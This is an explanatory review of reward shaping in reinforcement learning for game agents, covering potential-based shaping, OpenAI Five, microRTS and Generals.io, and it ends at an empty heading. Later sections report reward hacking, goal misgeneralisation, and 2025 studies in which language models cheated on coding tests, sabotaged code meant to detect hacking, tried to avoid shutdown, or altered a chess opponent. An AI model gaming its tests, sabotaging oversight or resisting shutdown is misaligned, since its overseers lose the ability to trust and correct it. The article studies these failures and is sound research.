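In the circling example, suppose both learners move from A to B. The first receives a reward of 0.9 and estimates B's value as 0, so its error is 0.9. The second receives no reward but estimates B's value as 1, so its error is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both then move to the goal. The first receives 3 − 1 = 2 after estimating 0, and the second receives 3 after estimating 1, so both errors are 2.

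The two tables always differ by the potential of each state, which is the same for every action in that state. Learners that choose actions by comparing entries in the table will therefore behave identically. Wiewiora calls this kind of selection rule an advantage-based policy. Common examples include always taking the action with the highest entry, and taking it most of the time with occasional random moves. The equivalence would fail for a rule that depended on the absolute size of the entries.

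When a game is small enough for its values to fit in a table, Wiewiora advises setting the table's initial values to the potentials and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping may still be useful in games with too many states for a table, such as Dota 2, because adding a reward is easier than making a neural network start with chosen values.

Because of this equivalence, a poor potential can slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives the agent wrong initial estimates, which the agent has to correct through experience. Estimates that start too low can be especially damaging. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to find a goal, where the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the game if the initial values are below the true ones. The time grows much more slowly if the initial values are too high and the game involves no luck, because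 each action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

### Endings, changing potentials and other players

The proof left a term γᴺΦ(last state), which disappears only if the game ends in a state with zero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this term can change which strategy the agent learns. In his example, an agent can end the game in one of two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the potential of the previous state, entering the first goal is worth 900 and entering the second is worth 109, so the agent learns to choose the goal with no reward. The same mistake occurs for any γ above about 0.1.

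In chess, a designer could easily make this error by using the agent's lead in pieces as the potential and keeping that potential in the final position. The agent would then earn a reward for finishing with more pieces, whether or not it wins. The potential has to drop to zero when the game ends, which cancels the shaping reward the agent earned for its lead. Grześ applies this rule to every state where training stops a game, including when the game reaches a time limit. If the same state comes up in the middle of another game, it can have its usual potential.

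Potentials can also change during training, for example to track the agent's value estimates as they improve. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the best policies stay the same as long as each state's potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived there. The potentials then cancel in the sum as before, because the number added when the agent enters a state is the number subtracted when it leaves.

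Suppose the potential of B falls from 2 to 1 while the agent is there. The agent received 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on arrival. If it loses only the new potential of 1 when it leaves, which is 0.9 after discounting, it gains 0.9 from the visit. Subtracting the old potential of 2 instead, which is 1.8 after discounting, makes the total zero.

The agent can converge even if the potential never stops changing, although some researchers had thought otherwise. However, Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because initial estimates can't reflect later changes to the potential. Researchers have used changing potentials to add curiosity bonuses without changing the best strategy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps updating a potential learned from an AI model's comparisons of images. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic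 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), how quickly a potential can change without making learning unstable is still an open problem.

The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once, as in self-play. The best policy for one player then depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best policy to preserve. Potential-based shaping instead preserves the game's Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. This matters most in team games, where one equilibrium can be much better for everyone than another.

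The rule about endings applies here too. In one of Grześ's examples, two agents can both earn 10 by coordinating, both lose 10 by failing to coordinate, or take a safe option worth 9. Failing to coordinate is not an equilibrium, because one agent can do better by switching to the safe option. But if the state where they lose 10 ends the game and has a large enough potential, failing to coordinate becomes an equilibrium.

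### The best policy and the policy that training finds

All these results concern how good each policy would be if the agent followed it. The choice of potential still strongly affects whether training finds a good policy in a limited time. If Φ(B) were 4 instead of 1 in the circling example, the move from B to the goal would have a total reward of 3 − 4 = −1. It would still be the best move, because going back would give a reward of −4. But the agent would receive a negative reward the first time it reached the goal. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by keeping the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

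Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested different potentials in two small games from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. The agent has 324 steps to cross a 9 × 9 grid to a goal near the opposite corner. A wall blocks the way in one game and a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into lava ends the game with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only an area of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares.

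The experiment consisted of 160 training runs, ten for each combination of game, view and reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. Both rose from -1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, so agents that learned sooner have higher scores.

| Game and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
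|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

In the lava game, the shortest-path potential helped a lot and the straight-line potential didn't help, probably because the agents had an exploration problem. With the larger view, when trained but unshaped agents ran out of time, they hadn't yet crossed the lava line in 88% of games. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, while the straight-line potential can rise towards the lava. The shortest-path potential's gain over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

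In the wall game, agents learned well without shaping, so shaping could improve little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning by a statistically significant amount. The shortest-path potential had an even lower average with that view because three of its ten runs never learned the task, but ten runs were too few to establish a difference.

In the lava game, the rule about endings gives lava a potential of 0, because stepping into it ends the game. Every other square short of the goal has a negative potential, so stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, with the straight-line potential, the step into lava adds about 0.5, while the best step forward adds only about 0.12. Over a whole game the shaping adds 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds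 to the immediate reward.

As this would predict, shaping increased early deaths. In the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps, agents with the larger view died in 23% of games without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%. In a simulation the extra deaths only waste time, but a robot that learned this way could damage itself.

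The three failed runs in the wall game are harder to explain. The agents went round in loops until time ran out. With negative potentials, the formula gives an agent a small positive reward for each step it stands still, and the total grows with the length of the game. Discounting cancels the effect in the agent's return, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small rewards still interfered with the training algorithm. They tested this by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of the game, which turned the small reward into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still failed, so the cause must lie at least partly elsewhere.

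The final comparison used a bonus that was not potential-based. It rewarded the agent for any reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty when the distance grew. None of the 20 agents trained with it (ten in each game) learned the task, and almost all of them ended up going in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of up to about 2, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal. When agents had the same view but were trained with the straight-line potential, which used the same distances, 17 of 20 learned at least part of the task.

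In these games, the form of the reward determined whether the agent learned anything, and the choice of potential determined whether shaping helped. It is uncertain how far this carries over to larger games. The experiment used one learning algorithm with standard settings, and it computed the potentials from a map that the agent could not see. The shortest-path potential may have helped partly because it gave the agent information from that map.

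The guarantee also requires the exact formula, which OpenAI Five's designers did not use. Under their reward, a hero keeps the 3.6 it receives for 600 gold at the start of a game. If they had treated the 3.6 as a potential, with a 14-minute horizon, the shaping would have subtracted about 0.26 per minute until the game ended, and the full 3.6 on the last move. Without these deductions, a policy that collects more gold can have a higher return than one that wins more games.

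## What shaped rewards can teach by mistake

When a reward doesn't quite match winning, an agent may merely gather more gold than it needs, but worse results are possible. In reward hacking, the agent earns a high reward through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the game. An agent can also play sensibly but put so much effort into earning shaping rewards that it neglects to win. Designers can tune a reward so closely to one learning algorithm that it fails with another. Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn to pursue a proxy that correlated with winning in training, and keep pursuing it where it no longer helps.

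### Tricks that earn reward

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, reported the circling bicycle in 1998. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, and their reward had the same flaw as the bonus for steps towards the goal in the two-square game. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they write that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is also very stable, so circling suited an agent that was still learning to balance.

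Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe how rewarding balance can also produce a circling bicycle. The agent earns a reward every second it stays upright, so if turning towards the goal risks a fall, it does better by never making that turn.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells the case of a soccer robot from the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and a touch 0.1. A robot that touches the ball five times a second earns as much in two seconds as it would from a goal, and it can keep doing this for the whole match.

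The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

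Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive in the bicycle and robot examples, because riding away from the goal or losing the ball would have cancelled the earlier reward.

DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, but OpenAI's account suggests a more basic mistake. The score was the whole reward, and it did not directly reward progress around the course. Making the target points potential-based would have cancelled them out and left the agent with no reason to race, so the designers first needed a reward for finishing.

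OpenAI suggested ways to avoid writing such a reward by hand. An agent that imitated people would finish the race because most people do, and a small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The designers could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. OpenAI warned that this could go wrong too, since an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant where it mattered a great deal.

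Careful design can't rule out hacking altogether. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other. They showed that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. Potential-based shaping ensures that the order stays the same.

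This is because a policy can mix behaviours in any proportion. Suppose one small change to a policy gathers more gold without affecting its chance of winning, and another raises its chance of winning without affecting its gold. Making the first change and the reverse of the second gives a policy with more gold and fewer wins. However, the theorem doesn't show that the loss is large or that training will find such a policy. Unhackable pairs of rewards also exist when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

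### Good habits that never finish the game

An agent that gathers resources, builds an army and attacks looks competent even when it isn't trying to finish the game, so this failure is harder to notice than the boat's absurd circling.

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) studied this problem in microRTS, a small real-time strategy game for research. In their hardest task, the agent had to defeat an opponent that moved at random but favoured attacking and gathering. The shaped reward gave 5 for a win, 7 for each combat unit, and 1 each for harvesting a resource, bringing it home, producing a worker and making a valid attack. It also gave smaller amounts for constructing buildings and approaching the enemy base.

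A single combat unit therefore earned more reward than a win. Discounting widened the gap, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a win 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight. That makes it worth 0.25, a quarter of the reward for harvesting one resource now. Agents trained on this reward learned many useful skills but often did not use them to end the game. In one recorded game, such an agent had still not beaten an opponent that played at random after 6,000 game ticks.

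Action guidance uses the shaped reward to find good behaviour without making it the main agent's objective. The method trains two agents at once:

- The helper learns from the shaped reward.
- The main agent learns only from the true objective, such as winning.

Early in training, the helper chooses 95% of the actions. Its share then falls, usually to zero, as the main agent takes over. Both agents learn from the same games. When the helper chose an action, the algorithm weights that experience in the main agent's training by the main agent's probability of choosing the action divided by the helper's. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, the experience counts half as much. The algorithm limits these weights to keep learning stable.

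Huang and Ontañón trained each version ten times on three tasks. The scores below are averages on the true objective, which was the number of valid attacks in the first task, the number of combat units in the second, and the result of the full game in the third (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss).

| Training method | Attacking | Building units | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objective only | 3.30 | 0.00 | -0.07 |
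| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, short handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | -0.06 |
| Guidance, short handover, skipping unrewarded play | 11.00 | 9.48 | -0.05 |
| Guidance, long handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, long handover, skipping unrewarded play | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Guidance, helper keeps half the actions | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |

In the full game, the shaped agents' win rate exceeded their loss rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 52 points for the best guided agents. The guided agents almost always learned to attack early with workers, an efficient way to beat a random opponent, and one was about to win at tick 440.

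The unit-building task shows that an agent can score well while playing badly. The shaped agents built nearly ten units on average, but they harvested every resource on the map before they started building. In recorded games, a shaped agent had three units at tick 1,410, while a guided agent that harvested and built at the same time had three at tick 890. The shaped agents scored slightly higher on this task than the short-handover agents, which built sooner, but would have been defenceless against an early attack.

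A longer handover gave the main agent more help in finding the true reward, which it needed in the full game. But in the unit-building task, agents with a long handover picked up the helper's habit of harvesting everything first. Results also varied widely between runs, and skipping updates from unrewarded play helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The best version for one task was a poor choice for another, so a designer would have to retune the method for each game.

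Designers can also phase out the shaping. Forbes and colleagues describe PIES, a method that gradually reduces the weight of the shaping terms to zero, so that the agent finishes training on the original reward. This restores the right objective but removes the guidance, so the designer has to decide when the agent can manage without it.

OpenAI Five kept its shaping terms until the end of training and still beat the world champions, so shaped rewards don't always make an agent neglect winning. The opponent may explain part of the difference, because a strong opponent in self-play can punish an agent for gathering resources long after it could have won, and a random player can't. Huang and Ontañón did not test their method against strong opponents.

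### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Designers usually find their rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it play, change the reward and try again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. An agent's play also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings, so this process may produce a reward that works only with that algorithm and those settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data well but new data badly.

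One test used a game called Hungry Thirsty, in which food and water lie in different corners of a small grid. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A game lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

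Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score. When they ranked them again with the discount factor lowered from 0.99 to 0.8, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and -1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.99 were not hungry for an average of about six steps per game, compared with 47 when the discount factor was 0.8.

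Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The rankings of 107 expert-written rewards were nearly unrelated for most pairs of algorithms. The highest correlation was 0.25, between PPO and A2C, two related methods that adjust a policy directly. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score with no shaping.

The researchers also observed 30 people, mostly doctoral students with experience of reinforcement learning, who each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score, but 97% of participants shaped the reward. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted it.

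The 68% figure probably includes some chance differences. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if any reward they had tried earlier beat their final choice by about four fed steps per game under any of three standard algorithms. Each comparison used an average over ten training runs, which can be unreliable. In the researchers' most extreme example, a reward averaged 46 fed steps per game over ten runs but only about 28 over 30 new runs. The evidence that overfitting happens, which comes from the experiment with 5,196 rewards, is stronger than the evidence of how often experts do it.

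The study also found that when food and water were in opposite corners, 53% of the submitted rewards made the wrong policy optimal. One participant assigned 1 to being fed and not thirsty, which they considered the best state, -1 to being hungry and thirsty, which they considered the worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Each number seems reasonable, but together they reward the agent for drinking forever.

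If the agent walks nine steps to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, and walks nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, it earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water instead, it earns 0.3 on most steps. When choosing reward values, 83% of participants ranked how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

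Overfitting a reward to one algorithm matters less to a team that only wants one strong agent than to researchers who compare methods. If a team tunes its reward with a certain component in place, removing the component may hurt the agent only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. This is a reason to be cautious about ablations of large game agents, including AlphaStar and GT Sophy. The best protection is to judge agents by a measure of success separate from the reward and to try the reward with several algorithms and discount factors, but few teams could afford to do that for an agent as expensive as OpenAI Five.

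### Learning a proxy from a correct reward

The previous failures come from the reward or how designers tune it. An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even when the reward is exactly right, because training only shapes behaviour in situations the agent meets. If gathering gold always helps to win in those situations, a policy that gathers gold for its own sake behaves the same as one that gathers it to win, so training doesn't favour either.

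Shaping makes an agent more likely to learn a proxy goal, such as gathering gold, instead of the goal of winning. A reward for gold directly strengthens the habit of gathering it, long before the agent wins often enough to learn what gold is for. Removing the reward late in training doesn't necessarily remove the habit. To unlearn it, the agent would also have to play games in which gathering gold makes it lose.

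A high win rate can't rule out that an agent has learned to pursue a proxy such as gold instead of victory, because the two may rarely conflict. Suppose they conflict in one game in 500, and the agent chases gold and loses each of those games. Its win rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI Five lost 0.6% of its public games, so such a weakness could easily have gone unnoticed. More games of the same kind would not help much, so a tester would have to create positions where gold and victory conflict.

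*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong purpose.

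Another of their experiments resembles the corridor with the key and the door. The agent needed a key to open each chest, and it received a reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent put off opening the last chests while it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

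Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (2022). Their agent collected apples, as well as shields that protected it from monsters. Training games were so short that monsters were nearly always around. In longer games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone.

It is debatable whether these agents have goals, since "run to the right" may be a simple habit with no representation of a destination. Either way, the agent misses the coin, and the remedy is to break the link between proxy and reward during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small percentage of training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

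This remedy works if the designer knows which proxy to look for. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find levels that expose the proxy automatically. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that runs past coins has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so selecting training levels for high regret makes these levels more common, even if they were rare at first. In grid worlds, agents trained this way were more robust than agents trained on random levels, but current methods didn't always remove the problem.

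### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner argued that a trained agent need not seek reward, though people often describe it as wanting reward. In his account, reward is a number in the training algorithm that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Those computations may be about coins, keys or enemy towers, and the agent need not represent reward at all.

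During OpenAI Five's match against OG, the network chose actions from its observations, and no training algorithm was adjusting it. If it attacked a tower, it did so because of tendencies that earlier rewards had strengthened. Turner's view implies that rewarding an agent for gold doesn't guarantee that it will value gold, and that nobody can determine the agent's goals from a list of reward weights.

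One could object that the distinction between seeking points and having a habit that earns them may make little practical difference. An agent that explores widely will try many behaviours, and training strengthens those that earn more. The CoastRunners agent ended up acting just as it would have if it had wanted points. Turner could reply that the two kinds of agent act alike only in situations like those in training. If the game stopped awarding points for the targets, an agent that sought points would leave the lagoon, while one with a habit of hitting targets would stay. OpenAI did not report such a test.

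Agents that plan are a more serious exception. MuZero, a DeepMind agent for board games and Atari video games, learns to predict rewards and searches for actions that lead to high predicted returns. Because it chooses each move partly by predicted reward, we can accurately call reward, or at least its estimate of reward, the target. OpenAI Five had no such search, so Turner's argument applies to it more directly, but the argument doesn't establish what OpenAI Five learned to pursue.

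Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, examined the hidden state of OpenAI Five's network, the set of numbers that serves as its memory from one step to the next. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to use these numbers to predict future events, including attacks on buildings, kills, deaths and the final result.

The predictions had to cover more time than the 34 seconds in each slice of training data. Raiman and colleagues gave each event a value of 1 when it happened and slightly less for every step before it. If a slice ended before an event occurred, they filled in the rest with the decoder's prediction at the end of the slice, much as a value function estimates rewards that have not yet arrived.

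The decoders could often predict which buildings the team would attack 30 to 90 seconds later. In the first game against OG, they predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the attack was about to succeed. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero arrived to defend. Predictions of the team's own targets stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's targets kept improving through version 56,000, the last one tested.

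So the hidden state contains information about what will happen next, but it is less clear whether this information is a plan. A decoder might work out from the heroes' positions that an attack is coming, as an experienced spectator could. Comparing it with a decoder that sees only the current state of the game would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers also didn't change the hidden state to see whether the agent then attacked somewhere else.

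Probes of the agent's hidden state don't reveal why it attacks towers. Destroying a tower earns the team a reward of 2.25 or more and also brings it closer to winning. An agent that valued towers for themselves and one that valued only victory would both attack, and a probe could predict the attacks equally well in either case. The hidden state also contained enough information to predict the winner, but this doesn't show that the agent used it to choose its actions.

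*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) studied a smaller network, an agent from the goal misgeneralisation experiments that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. The researchers identified 11 parts of the network that tracked the cheese's location, and by changing them they could partly control where the agent went. The agent sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. If OpenAI Five learned a similar mixture of goals, asking whether it valued gold or victory may be too simple.

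### Whether reward hacking spreads

A reward hack is a local problem if it is confined to one situation, but experiments with language models in 2025 raised the possibility that learning to hack can change an agent's behaviour more widely.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) gives the most detailed evidence that learning to cheat for reward can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways that earned no reward, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on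 code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The effects of rewarding hacking seem to have depended on whether the model understood it as cheating. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a line to the training instructions presenting hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

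*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that reward hacking can spread to new settings and other misbehaviour without reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models to imitate harmless examples of hacking, such as stuffing a poem with keywords that a grader checked for. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then hacked in new settings and also showed unrelated misbehaviour, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

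These results are weak evidence about agents like OpenAI Five. A language model learns from human writing that cheating goes with dishonesty and malice, and the experiment with the changed instructions suggests that this association causes much of the spread. A network trained from scratch on Dota 2 has no such writing in its training data. It can also act only as a player in the game, so it could not sabotage its designers' code even if training pushed it to.

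How an agent cheats depends more on the kind of agent it is than on whether it is playing a game. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked language models to win at chess against a much stronger program, and some tried to delete or alter the opponent instead of outplaying it. They could do this because they had access to the computer running the game, whereas an agent that can only move pieces is limited to exploits within the game itself.

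## Training on the game result alone

An agent whose only reward is the result of the game has no incentive to hoard gold or circle targets. But it also lacks the early feedback that shaping terms give, so its designers need another way to make results frequent and informative. In two-player games, an equally matched opponent meets much of this need.

### What an equal opponent provides

Self-play gives even an untrained agent frequent results, as long as the rules force a winner. The algorithm can learn from both sides' moves, so every game provides one set of moves with a reward of +1 and another with -1.

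Self-play keeps games close throughout training, and close games also make small improvements easier to detect. Suppose a change in play adds 20 Elo points. Against an equal opponent, it raises the win rate from 50% to 52.9%. Against an opponent 400 points weaker, it raises the win rate only from 90.9% to 91.8%, and detecting the difference takes about three times as many games.

An opponent can also make a shaping term unnecessary. If an agent neglects its economy, an opponent that doesn't will build a larger army and win. The agent can learn from its losses that resources matter, and it has no reason to gather more than it needs.

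The reward still arrives only at the end, so the agent needs a way to judge individual moves. Many systems train a value function that predicts the result from the current position. If the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.3 after a move, the algorithm can treat the increase of 0.2 as feedback on that move. Without discounting, this increase equals the potential-based shaping reward with the prediction as the potential. The agent learns this potential from results, so nobody has to write it by hand. However, a hand-written potential might help early in training, when the agent's predictions are poor.

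### Board games and Stratego

The best-known agent trained this way is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing itself, with no human games to copy and the result of each game as its only reward.

AlphaZero also had an advantage that most video game agents lack. As Berner and colleagues point out, it used Monte Carlo tree search during training, simulating possible continuations before each move. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and the network learns to choose that move directly. AlphaZero therefore gets feedback on every move as well as the game's result. But this kind of search needs an exact model of the rules and, in its usual form, a full view of the board.

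In Stratego, a board wargame, players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, an agent that learned the game from scratch. The paper estimates that Stratego's game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as Go's. DeepMind (2022) did not use tree search in DeepNash because the method could not handle so much hidden information. The agent still reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site.

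Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, argue that earlier expensive efforts at Stratego had not reached the level of top humans. Their agent combined self-play with search during play, and a paper on this line of work followed in *Nature* in 2026. According to Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the Stratego agent reached superhuman play with a single learner, whereas AlphaStar trained in a league of agents, some of which specialised in finding the others' weaknesses.

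The Stratego results show that fairly simple self-play can work even when players have to guess what the opponent has. Researchers have to train the same agent with and without shaping to find out what it adds.

### OpenAI Five without its shaping

In a small ablation, Berner and colleagues trained an agent on Dota 2 with a reward only for winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for the team's hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, and the agent was about 50 points above the hand-written program and 99 below the champion version. The result surprised the team, who had considered their shaping terms important for successful training.

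Most of the gap between the rating of the agent trained only on results and the champion's 254 can't be used to measure the value of shaping, because the ablation used far less training. The champion version came from a run that trained for 180 days over ten months. In OpenAI's small-scale experiments on batch size, runs covered about a week, and the baseline batch was at least 16 times smaller than the champion's. Nobody knows what rating the results-only agent would have reached with as much training as the champion.

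The fairer comparison is with a shaped agent trained at the same small scale. The agent without shaping needed many more games to reach the same skill. The discount factors also differed, giving the shaped agent a horizon of three minutes and the other a horizon of one hour, which lets a distant win keep much of its weight. The experiment therefore compares two workable training set-ups and doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

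After watching some games, the team thought the agent without shaping played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. We would expect this from the credit assignment problem, since far more decisions come between an opening move and the result than between the last fight and the result. OpenAI's shaped reward, by contrast, gave the most weight to events early in the game.

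### The first Generals.io agent

The most detailed evidence comes from Generals.io, a browser strategy game with several thousand active players. Two players each start with one square, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. The first to capture the other's general wins. Players move armies one square at a time, with a new turn every half second. They see only their own squares and the squares next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total army and land.

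A general produces one unit every two turns, and each ordinary square produces one every 50 turns. Once captured, a neutral castle produces units as fast as a general, but capturing it uses up 40 to 50 units, which the castle takes 80 to 100 turns to replace. The player is weaker during that time and stronger afterwards. An agent trained only on game results has to learn whether capturing a castle is worthwhile from games that may end hundreds of turns later.

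Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used both human games and shaping. Their agent first learned to imitate moves from 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player, and then improved through 36 hours of self-play on one graphics processor (GPU). They used potential-based shaping, where the potential was a weighted sum of the agent's leads in land (0.3), army (0.3) and castles (0.4).

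The agent reached the top 25 on the public ranking for one-on-one games. Without shaping, it tended to gather a large army and attack, which experienced players could fend off. With shaping, it built up an advantage first and took fewer risks. In 2,000 games between the two versions, the version trained with shaping won 71.9%.

The shaped agent's 71.9% win rate against the unshaped agent, equivalent to a lead of about 163 Elo points, may overstate how much stronger it was against opponents in general. Against the agent that had only imitated humans, the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped agent won 68.8%, a difference of only about 41 Elo points. The unshaped agent's aggression may have been a weakness that the shaped agent could exploit but the imitator could not.

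If the designers applied potential-based shaping exactly, it did not change the best policy, so the unshaped reward did not favour excessive aggression. The shaping more likely helped the agent get past a mediocre strategy within its limited training. The agent might also have got past it in a longer run without shaping.

### The agent that learned only from results

Straka, Lisý and Schmid then trained an agent without human games, shaping or a pool of earlier opponents. It started from random play and played only against its current self. The reward was +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, with no discounting, so the return was the result of the game. The training algorithm also included a small bonus for keeping the policy varied, which encourages exploration but carries no information about good play.

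Training took seven days on four GPUs. The agent then played on the public ranking for two months, came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. In records up to September 2026, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

The first record leaves little doubt that the agent was better than that player. The second is weaker evidence, since an equally strong player would do at least as well about 3% of the time. All these games came from the site's ordinary matchmaking, so the humans had less reason to prepare than for a formal match.

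Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ranked games, using six versions of the rating formula. The agent came first in all six, but in the version that gave the most weight to recent games, there was a 25% chance that some other player was at least as good.

The new agent also beat the 2025 agent by 22 games to 1, with the one loss caused by a failed connection. The result doesn't show that shaping was a mistake, because the new agent also had a different network and much more training. The team had rewritten the game simulator to run on GPUs, which made it thousands of times faster.

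### What shaping added in a controlled test

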